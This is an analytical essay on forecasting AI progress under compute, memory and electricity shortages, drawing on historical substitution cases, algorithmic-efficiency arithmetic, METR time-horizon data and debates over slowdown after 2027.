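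The choice matters a great deal to a forecaster. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months. Without compute growth, it would double every 7.6 months. If algorithms instead improve 60-fold a year, stopping compute growth only lengthens the doubling time from 1.5 months to 2. Both calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after compute stops growing, but all of these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly.

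### AI systems as researchers

The table on compute and researchers assumed a thousandfold increase in researchers over ten years. No laboratory could hire that many people, but it might run that many AI systems. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more of these systems, which could find still better algorithms. If σ is well above 1, the added AI researchers could replace much of the missing compute growth. If σ is 0.5, even a million AI researchers would at most double research effort in the table's example, because they would all depend on the same limited compute for experiments.

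AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. During a shortage, a chip used to run an agent can't be used for experiments, so a laboratory has to decide which use is worth more.

People can become the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, considers a laboratory where AI systems can do only a share α of research tasks. If L is the amount of human labour and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research capacity cannot exceed

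L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

for any σ below 1, even with unlimited compute. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 4 times what the people could do alone when AI systems can do half of the tasks, and 100 times when they can do 90%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback from better AI to better research is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or compute. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and reasoned in three steps:

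1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the experience of Anthropic, whose staff reported that its Claude models had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit was still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because it also depends on experiments. They conclude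 that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

The threshold also matters to a forecaster who expects no acceleration, because below it algorithmic progress slows once people and compute stop growing. In the simplest version of the model, with β and λ at 1 and a feedback of 9% a point, the yearly improvement in algorithms would fall from threefold to about 1.5-fold by the time they were ten times as efficient. That tenfold gain would take 3.6 years, compared with 2.1 at the old pace.

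The feedback may weaken if AI agents soon run out of improvements they can find. METR had agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' returns declined much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is only weak evidence about AI research in general.

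The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues put at threefold a year. If the true rate were tenfold and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% a point, and the reported 9% would exceed it. But this calculation is right only if a better algorithm raises capability as much as an equivalent increase in training compute. If many of the gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms add fewer points while compute is fixed, and the threshold rises again.

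## What the cases imply for forecasts that extend the trend

A forecast that extends an AI trend past a known shortage holds only if research changes direction, produces a working substitute and does so quickly. The table compares the shortages on these points.

| Case | Kind of scarcity | Visible in a price? | Research redirected? | Work on substitutes began | Delay | Effect on the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
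| Cotton, 1861–65 | War cut off the main supplier | Yes | Yes, towards Indian cotton | Partly before | 2–3 years for new gins | Output fell by up to half |
| US farm workers, 1964 | Government ended a work programme | Hardly, as wages stayed flat | Yes | Partly before | Little for known machines, longer for new ones | Farm values fell |
| Energy, from 1973 | Price shock for all users | Yes | Yes | Partly before | About 5 years for appliances, decades for the economy | Productivity growth slowed, only partly because of energy |
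| Trade restrictions, 2007 and 2010 | Limits on particular imports | No in 2007, yes in 2010 | Yes | Before and after | Research rose within about 2 years | Small losses |
| Training text, from about 2022 | Slow-growing stock, shortage expected | Barely | Partly | Mostly before | None visible | Progress sped up |
| AI chips in China, from 2022 | Export ban with gaps | No | Unclear | Mostly before | Unknown | Average lag of 7 months behind the US |
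| Memory, from late 2025 | Demand above world capacity | Yes | Too early to tell | Before | Months to reach common software | No visible slowdown |
| Electricity, from 2024 | Queues for grid connections | Partly | Too early to tell | Before | 18–36 months for small turbines | Largest sites still on trend |

Research responded to the shortage in nearly every case that economists have had time to study. The exception is the Chinese firms on the Entity List, which lost research partners as well as products. But in all of the cases, no invention begun after the shortage started kept total output on its old path. Rare earths come closest, but they are such a small part of costs that output would hardly have fallen even without new inventions. Where total output held up, users mostly adopted something that already existed, found more of the scarce input, or outbid other buyers for it.

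A visible price seems to matter less than induced innovation theory suggests. Chinese importers did more research after 2007 even though no market price showed what they had lost. Operators of AI models were slow to adopt stronger compression when memory prices rose several-fold. The comparison is rough because the importers had six years to respond and the operators had about one.

The cases differ most in how long the delay is relative to the speed of the trend. A delay of two or three years matters little in an industry that grows by a few per cent a year, but AI capability has been doubling in months, so the same delay would leave it far below a forecast that extends the trend.

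### The arithmetic of a replacement

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year.

If compute growth slows to twofold a year, efficiency has to improve 7.5-fold a year, up from threefold, to keep the product of the two at 15. Because these rates multiply, we should compare their logarithms, and log 7.5 / log 3 is about 1.8. Researchers would have to find savings 1.8 times as fast as before for as long as the slowdown lasted. The figure is 1.9 if efficiency was previously growing 2.8-fold a year, the rate that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) takes from Ho and colleagues.

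If the replacement takes two years to arrive, effective compute grows sixfold a year in the meantime instead of 15-fold. It falls short of the trend by a factor of 2.5 after one year and 6.25 after two. At 15-fold a year, growing by a factor of 6.25 takes log 6.25 / log 15 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. If growth then returns to 15-fold a year, every later milestone arrives about eight months late. Catching up with the original trend within another two years would take efficiency gains of nearly 19-fold a year.

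An eight-month delay is small compared with the usual disagreements about AI timelines, but the calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving threefold a year when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If fivefold growth in compute supports threefold growth in efficiency, twofold growth supports only 1.6-fold, because log 2 is 43% of log 5. Effective compute then grows 3.2-fold a year. After two years it is 22 times lower than on the old path, a delay of nearly 14 months. To keep to the old path, the replacement would have to raise annual efficiency growth from 1.6-fold to 7.5-fold.

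The next table repeats the calculation for other slowdowns, assuming that no replacement arrives for two years.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth needed | Delay after 2 years if efficiency is independent | Delay after 2 years if efficiency depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 4.2-fold | 3 months | 5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 6 months | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 7.5-fold | 8 months | 14 months |
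| None | 15-fold | 14 months | 24 months |

Growth could soon slow to the 3.6-fold rate in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, developers have made training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Leading developers should reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth falls to 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

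The 2.5-fold row shows how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than that only while the largest runs take a rising share of the world's chips. That share still has room to rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But a developer that starts with 12% and doubles its share every year would need the entire supply in about three years.

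### Trends that ended

Aircraft speed rose for decades and then stopped rising. The official speed record for jet aircraft was 606 miles an hour in 1945 and 2,193 in 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set the record that still stands fifty years later. Concorde entered service the same year and flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours. Some travellers paid far more than an ordinary fare for that speed, but airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without a successor. Drag near and above the speed of sound greatly increases fuel use, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the first Boeing 707s did in 1958.

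Processor speed, by contrast, grew much more slowly after 2004. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and 3,800 in 2004, a 58-fold increase. That year Intel cancelled a 4,000-megahertz version because of problems with heat, and 20 years later its fastest chip ran at only about 6,200. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead. Total computing power kept growing, but programs that have to work through one step after another gained much less from it than programs that can split their work into parallel parts, as AI training can.

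Forecasters rarely see trends like these, because they extend trends that are still running, and historians of technology mostly write about obstacles that somebody overcame. Suppose 100 trends each meet a serious shortage every decade, and half of them survive it. After three decades, about 12 are left, each having survived three shortages. A forecaster who studies only those 12 would expect them to survive the next shortage, but each has only a 50% chance.

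If some trends are more robust than others, a trend's record of surviving shortages is some evidence that it will survive the next one. Suppose half of all trends have a 90% chance of surviving each shortage and the other half have a 50% chance. A trend with no known record then has a 70% chance of surviving its next shortage. A trend that has already survived three is probably one of the more robust ones, and its chance of surviving a fourth is about 84%. The record justifies more confidence but leaves a considerable chance, about 16%, that the fourth shortage will end the trend.

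Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that recent AI progress could end in this way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat capability as the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-curve, x is time, α is the gap between one technology's midpoint and the next, and k is the number of technologies. Before the first midpoint, all k technologies are growing and the product grows roughly as e^(kx). The growth rate falls by about one unit as each technology matures, until growth stops. The product can look exponential for a long time, but it stays exponential only if a new technology joins whenever an old one levels off, which Kurzweil assumed would happen.

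Ge and colleagues' own fit to METR's data has held up less well. They fitted a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, which implies a ceiling at twice that month's time horizon. GPT-5, released two months later, managed tasks of about three hours, so the ceiling should be below six hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Ge and colleagues said they did not intend the fit as a rigorous forecast.

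### Looking back on CSET's forecast

In *AI and Compute*, published by CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) warned that compute growth could not last. They calculated the cost of continuing the trend OpenAI had found, in which the compute used for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. At constant prices, training a single model would cost more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

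They expected researchers to turn to more efficient algorithms and hardware, but doubted that this would fully make up for slower compute growth. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system, by a factor of 25, while the compute used for the largest models rose by a factor of 300,000.

Compute growth did fall below OpenAI's trend of doubling every 3.4 months. Since 2020 compute has doubled every 5.2 months and grown about 10,000-fold, whereas OpenAI's trend would have produced more than a million-fold increase. Yet Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* put the doubling time for the whole deep-learning era at six months, and on that measure growth never slowed. OpenAI had counted only the most compute-intensive models, which probably made its trend steeper. Lohn and Musser were right that a 3.4-month doubling could not last,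 but that rate may never have described the field as a whole.

Their prediction about efficiency is harder to judge. Mixture of experts, which they named as promising, has since spread widely, and efficiency gains of threefold a year are well above the earlier rate of 25-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. But the older figure is for image recognition and the newer one is for language. Researchers had good reasons to want efficiency even while compute was growing fivefold a year, so scarcity didn't necessarily produce the gains. Compute growth also didn't slow enough to test whether efficiency could take its place.

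Another CSET paper describes how a forecast based on one source of progress can miss gains from another. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of programming problems a model solved from about 65% to 75%, and a trillion-dollar model would apparently have reached only 90%. People had already pushed record scores past those levels by finding better ways to use existing models.

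### Lead times and the task horizon

Epoch AI's newer argument for a compute slowdown is that larger projects take longer. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. A data centre for $3 billion of computing equipment takes one to two years, and a new chip factory, which might become necessary at $300 billion, takes four to five. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, and the value of that compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

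The delay is so long because investors are likely to expand in steps, waiting for the returns on one step before paying for the next. Induced innovation can do little to shorten it, because investors lack evidence about returns and that evidence takes time to collect. Epoch AI suggests that better benchmarks could provide some of it earlier. Developers could also start on permits before they have funding, or try to build as quickly as xAI built its first large cluster. So far, lead times have not visibly slowed the largest data centres. Epoch AI expected developers to keep training compute growing fivefold for a year or two after 2025 by giving training a larger share of their chips, so any effect on training would only now be starting to appear.

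Whitfill and colleagues' projection, in which month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, depends on the relation between compute and the time horizon staying the same. They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms stay fixed while compute varies. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with a slope of 0.45. At that slope, 15-fold growth in effective compute a year doubles the time horizon about every 7 months, which matches METR's original trend. Sixfold growth doubles it every 10 months, and 3.2-fold growth every 16.

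The line bends slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the slowdown delayed week-long tasks by seven years rather than two. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to the shape of the curve, and data from only two model families are too few to determine it. Adding researchers to the model made little difference, since halving compute growth still reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

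Measured progress has been faster than either the old trend or the projection. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR's doubling times of 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. Part of this acceleration comes from a change in METR's set of tasks, because the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the older set, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). These figures don't refute the projection, because it has compute growth slowing only from about 2028.

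A report that METR published in November 2026 challenges the assumption that capability growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR found that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

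Outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

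Even if METR is right, the finding shows only that a new driver can raise the growth rate while compute keeps growing, not what would happen if compute growth slowed. And companies would want AI help with research even if nothing were scarce.

### Persistence or slowing from 2027

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The blogger thezvi goes further and argues from simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement is perhaps less than a year away, meaning that AI systems would develop their successors.

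In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". One reason he gave is that reinforcement learning has been cheap to scale up because spending on it started so small. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $10 million on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning spending tenfold brings the total to $200 million, less than double. Raising it tenfold again brings the total to $1.1 billion. Ord thought developers had roughly these two tenfold increases left, and that engineering improvements and new chips would also keep progress fairly fast in 2026. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* similarly predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute spending.

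Ord is also pessimistic about the gains from more compute. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If better algorithms count as extra compute, a millionfold increase takes about five years when effective compute grows 15-fold a year and nearly eight when it grows sixfold. Halving the error could still make a large practical difference, so this doesn't directly imply slower progress in what models can do.

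*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that algorithms would still improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold if investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Effective compute would then grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however fast compute grows. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a tenfold gain takes about four years. The forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* is closer to the second case. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at about the same time.

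These forecasters disagree less about the near future than about whether another way to scale will appear when reinforcement learning becomes expensive. METR looked ahead only to late 2027, and most of the predicted slowdowns begin in 2027 or later and could be gradual at first. Ord says nobody knows whether another way to scale will appear. The cases suggest looking for a candidate that already works on a small scale, and AI assistance with research is the obvious one. But it runs on the same chips as experiments, so it would replace missing researchers better than missing compute.

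They also disagree about how to measure progress. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, from June to October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR and Ord accept that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so a benchmark trend could continue after progress on ordinary work slows.

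### Signs to watch

A forecaster can check several things as a shortage develops.

| What to watch | A substitute is working | The constraint is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input needed for a fixed result, such as chip-hours to reach a given score | Falls faster than before the shortage | Falls at the old pace or more slowly |
| Algorithmic efficiency when compute growth slows | Improves faster than before | Slows along with compute |
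| Leading developers' use of the substitute | In everyday operation | Mostly in announcements and tests |
| Share of papers and patents about saving the input | Rises and stays up, with results that others can repeat | Stays flat, or rises without usable results |
| Waiting times for chips, turbines and connections | Shorten while output grows | Lengthen, or shorten because customers cancel |
| Performance on real work | Keeps pace with benchmarks | Falls further behind benchmarks |

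Input prices are an ambiguous sign of progress. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work, so high prices can accompany fast progress. A falling price is a good sign if developers need less of the input for the same result, but not if they have given up projects that depended on it.

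The first year of data may also be misleading. In the earlier example, where compute stops growing, it took several years to see whether researchers could replace the missing experiments. So if efficiency holds up for the first year of a compute slowdown, that is little evidence that researchers have found a replacement.
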